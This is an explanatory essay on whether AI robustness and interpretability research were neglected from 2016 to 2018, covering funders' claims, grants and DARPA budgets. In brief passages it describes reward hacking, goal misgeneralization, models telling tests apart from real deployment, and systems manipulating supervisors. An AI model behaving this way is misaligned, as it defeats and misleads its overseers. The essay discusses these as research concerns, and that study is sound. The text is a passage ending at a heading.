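# Were Robustness and Interpretability Research Neglected? The Claims of 2016–2018 and What Happened Since

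## Neglectedness, interpretability and robustness explained

Interpretability and robustness are branches of research on machine learning. Machine learning is a method of building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability research tries to make the workings or decisions of a trained model understandable to people. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour acceptable when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. Both have commercial uses. A bank wants to know why its software turned down a loan, and a carmaker wants its software to recognise a stop sign in fog.

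Between 2016 and 2018, a small group of funders and researchers gave another reason to value the two fields. They argued that advanced AI might one day cause a catastrophe, that very little money went into preventing one, and that these fields were among the technical problems worth supporting. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, made its case in a 2016 post. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on a global scale, either from the misuse of advanced AI or from loss of control over it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The funders called work that was short of money "neglected", a word that has a more exact meaning in their writing than in ordinary speech.

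### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Open Philanthropy wanted to choose causes by how much good a grant would do, whereas donors often choose causes they already care about. It compared causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Tractability is whether extra money can bring real progress. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to what it could productively use. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) credits the scheme to Holden Karnofsky, who published it in 2014.

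Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (November 2025) illustrates neglect by comparing cancer and tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but receives roughly a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Tuberculosis research therefore gets about a twelfth as much per death. The organisation will still fund work in a crowded field if the problem is large enough, and over the past decade it has put increasing weight on importance relative to the other two criteria.

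The criteria are more useful as quantities. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines three: the good that solving the whole problem would do, the fraction of the problem that doubling resources would solve, and a term that shrinks as existing resources grow. Their product is the good done by one more dollar. Funders need this figure because the average value of a field's past achievements is a poor guide to what the next grant will do.

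### What an extra dollar buys

Neglect matters because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money has to go to harder or less valuable ones. The usual assumption is more specific: progress grows with the logarithm of resources. If R is the money going into a field and k is a constant that reflects how much good the field can do and how readily it yields, then

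progress = k × ln R

and the value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R.

If spending on a field rises from $0.6 million to $60 million a year, the value of an extra dollar falls from k/600,000 to k/60,000,000, a hundredth as much. Each doubling of resources adds the same progress (about 0.69k), but doubling from $0.6 million costs another $0.6 million, while doubling from $60 million costs another $60 million. Strictly, R should be everything ever spent on the field, and annual spending is a fair stand-in only while it grows at a steady rate.

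Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, derives the logarithm by modelling a field as a collection of separate problems. Their difficulties span several powers of ten, with about as many problems in each range, and the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who begin with the easy problems therefore need about ten times as much money to solve those in the next range, for about the same benefit. The result holds only roughly if they choose less well. In a version where researchers work on every problem at once, doubling the money from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.9 with 200 problems and 1.4 with 100, compared with 2 for an exact logarithm.

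Some data support the curve. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially, although it is unclear how much of that comes from easy discoveries running out. He also warns that the rule breaks down at the very start and end of a field, citing Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors, which fits a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones. That exception could matter for a subject as young as AI safety was in 2016. With square-root returns, a hundredfold rise in spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a tenth of what it was, rather than the hundredth that logarithmic returns imply.

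The assumption can fail in more damaging ways:

- **Some work needs a minimum scale.** A vaccination programme that has to reach billions of people gains almost nothing when its budget goes from $1 million to $2 million. Below the threshold, neglect is a reason to expect little from an extra dollar, unless more money follows. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales, but is not sure of it.
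- **The existing money may pursue a different goal.** Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, yet 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from the much larger sums that go into other biomedical research. Counting only the institutes makes the problem look emptier than it is. Counting all of biomedicine makes it look fuller.

Others may also have left a problem alone for good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is likely to be a weak guide to what more money would achieve when other funders are well informed, reasonably rational and share one's values. It is a better guide when values differ, so somebody who cares much more than most people about future generations should expect to find good opportunities that others passed over. The comparison also depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that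 a motivated person can make a cause look more or less pressing by defining it narrowly or broadly, which is easy to do with a word like "interpretability".

### Distribution shift and robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as when a medical image classifier moves to a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. Their score is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions that supplied its training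 data and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the gap seems to come from a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which institution had taken an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Simply knowing the institution, and ignoring the patient's lungs, earns a score of 0.861 on the pooled images. The researchers then built training sets to test this explanation. When both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When they introduced a tenfold difference, its home score rose and the gain did not carry over to Indiana. (Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 0.815 itself is loose.)

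Formally, a shift means that P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) highlights one case covered by this definition, in which the inputs look exactly as before but their relation to the answer has changed. For example, a new virus might leave the same shadows on the lung as an old one. Whether a shift causes a failure depends on what changed and whether the model relied on it.

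Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably through such a shift, or against inputs chosen to cause failure. Researchers call the second kind adversarial robustness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the stop sign to show how difficult ordinary conditions can be. Driving software has to recognise a sign that is tilted or half hidden, and disregard one on somebody's shirt. The paper's adversarial cases include malware whose author alters it until a detector lets it through.

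When a system cannot be robust to an unusual input, it can at least detect that the input differs from its training data, and then defer or stop. This is called out-of-distribution detection. For example, a pneumonia classifier that receives a picture of a knee should pass it to a radiologist. A detector that looks only at the inputs would still miss the new virus. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to warn human operators and trigger a safe fallback, with few false alarms, since operators tire of them.

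A shift can cause goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but choose the wrong destination. Engineers usually find this more worrying than incompetence, because the system carries out the wrong plan well.

### Looking inside a model

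Two branches of interpretability matter here. Explainable AI produces explanations of individual decisions for users, auditors or engineers, such as a note telling a loan applicant that a short credit history counted against them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal features and computations that produce a model's behaviour. In the loan case, researchers would look for whatever inside the network represents a short credit history, then trace how the network uses it. Texts from 2016 often use "transparency" or "understandability" for either branch.

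Chest X-rays again show what inspection can add to testing. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that other groups had reported as highly accurate, and found that it lost half its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps often highlighted the small markers that radiographers use to distinguish left from right, whose style differed between the positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the predictions shifted with the markers, and did so more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

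DeGrave and colleagues also found that some suspect cues, such as the patient's position, carried over to the other hospitals. A model that relies on these cues could pass an external test for the wrong reasons, and only inspection would reveal this. However, they turned to the maps after the model had done badly on the external test, so the first warning came from the test rather than from inspection.

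*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) has a small example of that. An agent in a simple simulated world learned to reach a goal consistently while avoiding lava. Its policy was a decision tree, a branching set of tests that a person can read. Reading the tree showed that the agent had learned enough for this one layout but had not learned the general goal. When the positions of the goal or the lava changed, the agent got stuck. Safety researchers hope to find flaws this way, by inspecting a model before they see it fail, but this tree was readable by design, unlike large neural networks.

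### Why either field might bear on catastrophe

The argument extends the hospital problem to systems with far more influence. In a list of research topics for applicants to its AI fellowship, Open Philanthropy imagines systems much more capable than people across a broad range of tasks, acting on their designers' behalf and responsible for most human influence over the world. Training makes a system perform well on its training distribution, but the system may perform arbitrarily badly on inputs outside that distribution. Open Philanthropy singles out the case where the system has learned its objective incorrectly. A hospital can withdraw a bad classifier and go back to its radiologists, but people who had handed over that much influence might not be able to take it back.

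Tests before release offer only partial reassurance, because a system could behave well in them and badly in conditions they did not cover. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. For a model that can do so, release is a distribution shift that testers would struggle to reproduce. Inspecting the model's internals might then reveal a problem that the tests missed. Out-of-distribution detection would help after release, by stopping the system or calling in a person when conditions become unfamiliar.

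The X-ray and lava cases make the individual steps believable, but they do not show that the same methods work on systems this powerful. Even if they did, robustness would not be enough for safety, because a system can pursue the wrong objective very reliably. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Three separate questions

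Calling these fields neglected conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether everyone neglected the research, whether the people concerned about catastrophe neglected it, and whether research that others do for their own reasons helps address that concern.

Part of the confusion arises because definitions of neglectedness count different funders. In *Cause Selection*, an earlier page from its years as Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving preferred causes that received less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". The 2025 article names donors, businesses and governments. Under the older wording, a field could have many corporate laboratories working in it and still look neglected.

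The rest comes from why people do the work. Risk-motivated research has the stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Mainstream research addresses the same technical problems for scientific, commercial, military or regulatory reasons, and often aims at commercial reliability, the degree to which a product works as its buyers and regulators require in ordinary use. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort and adjusts its estimate of solvability for the rest, but it also suggests weighting all effort by how well it points at the problem. In the notation above, that gives

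R = R_risk + s × R_main

where s is the share of mainstream spending that does as much for safety as risk-motivated spending would.

Suppose a hypothetical field has $1 million of risk-motivated money and $100 million of mainstream money. If none of the mainstream work helps, R is $1 million. If a tenth of it helps, R is $11 million, and an extra risk-motivated dollar is worth an eleventh as much. If all of it helps, R is $101 million. With the same budgets, the field could be nearly empty or crowded, and spending figures cannot show which without some evidence about s.

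Some research presented as safety work may even increase risk by making systems more powerful in general, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a method that makes a model more dependable on unfamiliar tasks may also make it more capable, and may persuade a company to release it sooner. If the added danger outweighs the protection, more spending makes the world less safe. A curve that only rises with R cannot represent this.

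## What funders and researchers wrote from 2016 to 2018

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made the main public case for funding this work in May 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he rated AI risk as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable, and planned to make it a major priority that year. He applied "neglected" to the whole cause of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, which can be neglected even if some problems within it are crowded. He listed transparency and robustness among technical problems that might be worth working on, but did not claim that either was short of researchers or money.

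In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier review with the same main title, Open Philanthropy suggested funding research on the "robustness, predictability, and goal-alignment" of advanced AI. But when it wrote about neglect, it was again referring to the subject as a whole, which it thought was getting little attention from philanthropists.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky was mainly concerned with "transformative AI", his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. Such a system might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing the goal its programmers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind, or by failing to detect that its circumstances had changed. Testing might not reveal the problem, because it might emerge only in complicated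 real situations. He did not think these risks applied to the AI systems of 2016.

His case that more money would help has four premises:

1. Research on AI and machine learning is a large and growing field with plenty of academic and corporate support, but most of it does not aim to reduce these risks.
2. The field's culture and institutions give researchers little incentive to engage with the risks, and the few organisations that focus on them employ few people with experience of mainstream research.
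3. Useful technical work is possible now, even if transformative AI is decades away.
4. Open Philanthropy's grants would not duplicate what other funders are doing.

He concluded that much more useful work was possible than was being done, and that a philanthropist could help close the gap.

He had some evidence about the field's culture. Open Philanthropy had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoken to 25, most of whom had not spent much time on the risks. It also met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk. This looks more like a lack of incentive than hostility. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, found researchers less receptive at that summer's White House symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers often insisted that talks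 cover only short-term issues.

Whether useful work was possible had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to give significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any technical work done now would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of it arriving within 20 years, in which case the methods might not change so much, and partly because of conversations about open technical problems. He saw four ways in which work on those problems could help:

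- The solutions might directly reduce the risk of accidents.
- They might be stepping stones to techniques that do.
- The work might clarify which properties are desirable both in present systems and in later ones.
- It might build a community of people who would eventually work on the longer-term risks. That would be difficult without concrete problems to give them.

Karnofsky also said that supporting a growing field could be useful even if the specific work was not. A grant for robustness research could therefore achieve one of his aims, building a community, without making any system more robust, so later progress in robustness only partly tests whether he was right.

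When Karnofsky considered whether his grants would duplicate other funding, he pointed to Elon Musk, the main funder of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a non-profit at the time. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. But he thought the case that the work was neglected left "plenty of room for doubt". Several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and he allowed that they might end up pursuing essentially every relevant angle and make his grants superfluous. He also worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, might be an echo chamber.

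Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make, and he considered his senior staff's time scarcer than funding. The shortage he described was largely of qualified people and worthwhile projects, which more money would not fix quickly.

His list of technical problems has six groups. Transparency, understandability, and robustness to large changes in input (or at least detection of them) all belong to one group, "reliability and usability of machine learning techniques". The other five are:

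- learning human values
- preventing undesirable behaviour in systems that learn by reward
- formal verification
- better theory about which properties powerful systems should have
- an approach devised by the researcher Paul Christiano

He explained one problem at length, that of a system tampering with its own reward signal. This problem belongs with the second of these.

All four premises could be true even if thousands of people worked on robustness for commercial reasons, because Karnofsky measured effort by its aim. In the earlier notation, he argued that R_risk was small but did not estimate s, the share of mainstream spending that does as much for safety. His argument supports the claim that robustness was neglected only if we also assume that mainstream robustness work would not help much with advanced AI. The technical papers of the same year discuss that assumption in more detail.

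### Robustness in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that they considered ready for experiments. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper with the complaint that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five problems:

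- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It covers up a mess so that it can no longer see it.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn which items to throw away when people can check its choices only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that worked in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

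Karnofsky updated his own post with a link to the paper. Two days earlier, in a short notice titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) had recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. The paper is good evidence of what the funder wanted, but not an independent check on the funder's judgement.

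"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also does not support the claim that robustness was neglected. Amodei and colleagues reported "a sizable body of prior work" on distributional shift and safe exploration, and less on reward hacking and side effects. Transparency gets one line near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness, and security, with attacks on machine learning systems listed under security. Amodei and colleagues said that substantial work existed on these topics and considered it urgent and promising, but outside their paper's focus. They chose their five problems because these were concrete and ready to test, which is closer to tractability than to neglect.

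Their review does explain why a large literature might still be inadequate. They wanted a model that would often perform well in new conditions and detect when it was performing badly. Speech recognition systems of the time failed at both. A system trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and was often highly confident in its mistakes.

One standard remedy assumes that the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer does not. Writing p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the distribution in use, the assumption is

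p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

If it holds, a developer can estimate the model's error in the new setting from the old data, by giving each training example the weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

Suppose portable scanners took 1% of a classifier's training X-rays but take half of the X-rays at a new hospital. Each portable image gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. In a training set of 1,000 images, ten portable images carry half of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could distort the estimate. If the training set contains no portable images, the method has none to reweight. Amodei and colleagues write that the variance of such estimates becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close.

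For safety, they were more worried that nobody can test the assumption, because testing it requires correct answers from the new setting, and a system in use usually has few or none. A new virus that leaves the same shadows as an old one would violate the assumption without changing the images. The weighted estimate would still look fine, so the model's errors would go unnoticed.

The alternatives also had weaknesses. Economists had developed methods that assume less about the data, but machine learning researchers had done little with them, and it was unclear whether they would scale to complex tasks. Developers could also train a model on several different distributions and hope it would work on a new one. Another approach only estimates how often the model is wrong, using unlabeled data. In principle, it can detect that a model is failing even when the new inputs look nothing like the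 old ones. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers had mostly not explored what an agent should do after detecting such a failure, such as gathering more information or trying something low-risk first.

### A stricter standard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, published a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* sets out eight topics, which it describes as broader and less well explored than those of Amodei and colleagues. One of the eight, inductive ambiguity identification, is nevertheless almost the same as distributional shift. Its aim is to build a system that detects when its training data do not settle the right answer, and then asks a person.

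They explain it with an old parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks all came from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to judge brightness instead. Zech and colleagues later found the same kind of shortcut in networks trained on chest X-rays.

One method they discuss, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps a list of every rule that still fits the evidence and answers only when all the rules agree. For an American tank in sunshine, a rule about tank type and a rule about brightness give different answers, so the system asks a person, whose answer eliminates at least one rule. In the simplest case, with 100 candidate rules, one of them correct, and a person who never errs, the system asks at most 99 questions and never gives a wrong answer. However, efficient versions existed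 only for simple sets of rules, and the guarantee depends on the correct rule being on the list from the start. Neither condition is realistic for a large neural network.

Taylor and colleagues wanted roughly this strong a guarantee: after some initial period, the system makes no significant mistakes. They considered a method that produces a set of possible answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, but judged it insufficient because a single error by a highly capable system could be very harmful. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably be happy with 95%, so mainstream research could make much commercial progress without solving their problem.

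Taylor and colleagues treated transparency in a similar way. They discussed it as part of the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is hard to judge. A system asked to write a novel, for instance, may be able to plagiarise more easily than a person can detect it. Seeing the system's internal reasons would help. They reviewed a fair amount of existing research, including ways to visualise what a neural network represents, methods that explain one decision by approximating the model around that case, and models simple enough to read in full. They called more transparent systems "a good first step", but said the work so far had not dealt with a system that might manipulate its supervisors.

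The closest thing to a claim that robustness, by name, was neglected comes from a researcher's project summary. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a $255,160 award from the Future of Life Institute to Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, for a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". According to the summary, existing theory and algorithms focused mainly on fitting the training data. This is a complaint about what the methods could do and gives little evidence of how many people were working on them, so it is compatible with the sizable literature that Amodei and colleagues found.

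These texts support a narrow claim better than a broad one. Plenty of people studied distribution shift, and some studied transparency, but existing methods did not offer the assurance one would want for systems far more capable than those of 2016. If that is right, s was low but probably not zero, since both groups built on the mainstream literature. None of the texts estimates s.

### Dewey's 2017 talk

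A year after Karnofsky's post, Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) that neglectedness "still looks really high", because few other funders had moved into the area although interest in advanced AI had grown. He was again describing the whole area. His two technical priorities were reward learning, in which a system learns what people want by interacting with them, and reliability in situations that training did not cover; he did not list interpretability.

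Dewey illustrated the problem of misaligned AI with a picture of a panda that someone had altered so that a neural network would misclassify it. He said such pictures were only a simple example of misalignment and far from the whole problem. Dewey, a funder, considered the cause very neglected, yet he called these pictures "a recent, really hot topic in machine learning". Both descriptions can be right if one counts people by their reasons for doing the work, as Karnofsky did.

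Dewey also reported a disagreement among researchers. Some thought that making AI systems do what people want was so closely related to making them useful that researchers would solve the problems along the way. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach, and thought the work should already have begun. Most were somewhere in between. If the optimists were right, ordinary commercial research would solve most of the problems and extra funding for safety would add little. Dewey was highly uncertain who was right, but thought that building a research field made sense anyway, because at worst the field would exist and the problems would turn out to be easier than he had expected.

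### Reasons given for grants

On its grant pages, Open Philanthropy mostly gives reasons other than the neglect of robustness or interpretability itself. If it had thought either was neglected, those pages would be a natural place to say so.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in July why it was giving $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a leading academic laboratory. It expected the grant to draw talented students into safety research, and it let Yoshua Bengio, the laboratory's leader, choose the projects. It described the laboratory as already fairly well-funded, with limited ability to use more money. Bengio estimated that he could productively spend $400,000 a year on safety research, and Open Philanthropy funded the full amount. The limit in this case was the number of people ready to do the work, much as Karnofsky had suggested.

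Open Philanthropy gave Liang's group at Stanford $1,337,600 over four years, starting the same month. It listed three goals for this grant and similar ones: to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety as a field.

A $100,000 gift to Stanford was closer to robustness research. It supported work by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr on machine learning security, which looks at how badly a model can behave in the worst case. Open Philanthropy expected such work to be very important for AI safety, and thought highly of Tramèr. It described the gift as "a small nudge" to move the field in a good direction. That description fits a field that is already active, and Open Philanthropy did not argue that this one lacked money.

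The closest thing to an argument from neglect is in a much smaller grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 to the Distill Prize, an award for clear explanations of machine learning ideas, whose other funders included Olah and DeepMind. It called explaining these ideas clearly an important problem that often lacked institutional support. It hoped the prize would encourage a culture of understanding how machine learning systems work, a goal close to interpretability. But the prize rewarded explanations of general concepts, whereas interpretability research tries to find out what a particular network has learned.

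MIRI's grants suggest that neglect alone was not enough to attract large funding. Few people elsewhere worked on its questions, yet Open Philanthropy gave it only $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy later explained that it had been unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach relative to other research directions and had found the quality of the research hard to judge. In 2017, it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

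In May 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded its first AI fellowships, giving seven doctoral students about $1,245,000 in total over five years. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes Aditi Raghunathan as interested in making systems provably reliable in the presence of adversaries, and Ruth Fong as interested in explaining the internal representations of neural networks. The other fellows worked on different subjects, including poker and how people acquire language. Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in AI's long-term effects. As with the Montreal grant and the gift for security research, it did not justify the awards by saying that robustness or interpretability was neglected.

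Open Philanthropy treated the two fields as priorities in the fellowship's list of suggested topics, sorting many of the topics into reward learning, reliability (its word for robustness) and interpretability. Interpretability might let people check whether the goal a system has learned would lead to good behaviour, and help a supervisor see how the system reaches its decisions. Open Philanthropy chose these categories by imagining very powerful systems built with the methods of the time and asking how they might go wrong. It warned that its examples probably over-represented recent papers and authors it had spoken to.

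However, the surviving version of the list mentions Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, so it cannot show what Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2018. Dewey's talk included only two of the three categories, and Open Philanthropy may have added interpretability at any time after that. Fong's fellowship does show that it was already funding interpretability work by May 2018.

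## Money and people counted when the claims were made

In February 2017, nine months after Karnofsky's post, Seb Farquhar published an estimate of AI safety funding on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, republished it. The AI Impacts version, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), lists totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.

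Spending had roughly doubled two years in a row, but it started from almost nothing. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Even the 2016 total is less than a hundredth of annual spending on tuberculosis research, Coefficient Giving's example of neglect. So Karnofsky was right that very little money was spent with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe. The totals are less useful for judging whether robustness and interpretability were neglected, because of what Farquhar chose to count.

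### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work and projects that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the relevant share from its list of projects. He also tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, which was often later than the year a funder announced it.

The timing matters most for the Future of Life Institute, which awarded grants to many small university projects in 2015. Farquhar assumed that every grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This assumption puts about $94,000 of Percy Liang's $255,160 award for failure detection and robustness in 2016 and about $79,000 in 2017.

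His figures for companies are much rougher. He talked to researchers inside and outside the companies, estimated how much time people there spent on safety, and multiplied it by $300,000 per full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He thought Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them very recent hires. He put OpenAI at about one and a half and Google Brain at about a half. MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Together, the four groups had about a dozen people.

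High salaries also inflate the growth in his totals. Farquhar noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model, without necessarily doing more work. Several important researchers had made that kind of move, so effort probably grew more slowly than spending.

The most important limit of Farquhar's data, which he stated openly, is that they leave out anyone working on verification, control, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". He explained that mainstream computer science is hard to assess for relevance and that its budgets are hard to obtain. His totals therefore exclude a professor who studied transparency out of scientific curiosity, however useful the work was for safety. In the notation used earlier, he measured R_risk and left out R_main.

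### The share that went to the two fields

Farquhar's totals also include strategy, ethics, outreach and much technical work on other subjects. Eight of his entries for 2016 clearly relate to explanation, failure detection, robustness or security.

| Organisation | Project | 2016 spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | AI safety research team | 0.15 |
| Stanford | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | 0.09 |
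| Stanford | Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents | 0.09 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explanations for Complex AI Systems | 0.07 |
| Oregon State | Robust and Transparent AI via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | 0.07 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | 0.05 |
| University of Illinois at Chicago | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | 0.05 |
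| University of Melbourne | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | 0.04 |
| **Sum** | | **0.61** |

The sum, about $610,000, is 9% of the 2016 total. Farquhar did not group his entries this way. The selection here is based mostly on project titles, and a stricter or looser one would change the result. A quarter of the sum also comes from a single guess about Google Brain, based on informal conversations that suggested half a full-time post there, including Chris Olah's work.

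Adding three projects on formal verification raises the sum to $730,000, or 11%. Farquhar did not divide DeepMind and OpenAI's combined $1.45 million by topic. If all of it had gone to robustness and interpretability, the original sum would rise to $2.06 million, or 31% of the total. That is surely too high, but it is an upper limit for the money he counted. MIRI's main technical programme cost $1.75 million that year, and Farquhar described its agenda as placing little emphasis on deep learning.

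For 2017, the same eight entries fall to $540,000 because the Future of Life Institute's grants were starting to run out. The forecast predates Open Philanthropy's July grants to the Montreal laboratory and to Liang's group at Stanford, so it doesn't include them. Spread evenly over four years, those two grants add about $930,000 a year, although they paid for AI safety research in general. Risk-motivated funding for the two fields was therefore growing, but probably remained in the low millions of dollars at most.

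80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Dividing Farquhar's forecast by 100 gives $105,000 per person, which is believable for a mix of academics and company researchers. If the headcount covers only people who considered safety their job, it has the same limit as the budget. It also isn't broken down by topic.

### DARPA's programme on explainable AI

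Farquhar's count did not include much larger sums. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI in August 2016, three months after Karnofsky's post. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) asked for machine learning methods that would let users understand a system's decisions and judge when to trust it. One of its examples was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system has recommended investigating some activity.

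The programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed applicants the next day. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he wrote that DARPA expected to fund roughly eight to twelve teams building explainable systems, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. That implies a total of $6.4 million to $24 million a year, excluding another team that would study the psychology of explanation.

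Daigle (2017) reported in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* that a team led by Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, had won a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. The company's partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and a small engineering firm. The team had about $2 million a year, which was more than three times the $610,000 in the table above and slightly more than MIRI's main technical programme had.

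DARPA reports the whole programme's budget in documents it prepares each year to justify its spending. Its *Information & Communications Technology* (2017) lists nothing for explainable AI in fiscal year 2016, and the February 2018 document of the same name lists $11.09 million for fiscal 2017, the programme's first year. That is more than Farquhar forecast for all of AI safety in calendar year 2017, including outreach and strategy, though the comparison is inexact because the US fiscal year starts in October.

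Later figures come from DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), which also covers Assured Autonomy, a related programme on robustness.

| Fiscal year | Explainable AI ($ million) | Assured Autonomy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.09 | 0 |
| 2018 | 17.45 | 15.70 |
| 2019 | 18.83 | 17.52 |
| 2020 (requested) | 26.05 | 25.55 |
| **Sum** | **73.42** | **58.77** |

The sum for explainable AI, about $73 million, is not a final cost because the programme continued into 2021 and the 2020 figure is only a request. DARPA had requested $23.84 million for 2018 and $22 million for 2019, and later reduced both figures. Some of the 2018 reduction probably reflects work that moved to Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of the explainable AI programme.

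The dates support Karnofsky's claim better than the totals do. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency formulated the programme in 2015 and that the research began in 2017. When Karnofsky wrote, DARPA was still planning it and had budgeted nothing for that year. A broad claim of neglect would have been harder to defend in 2018. *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI* shared the call for proposals on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, so some people concerned about AI risk did know about the programme.

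### Whether DARPA was buying the right thing

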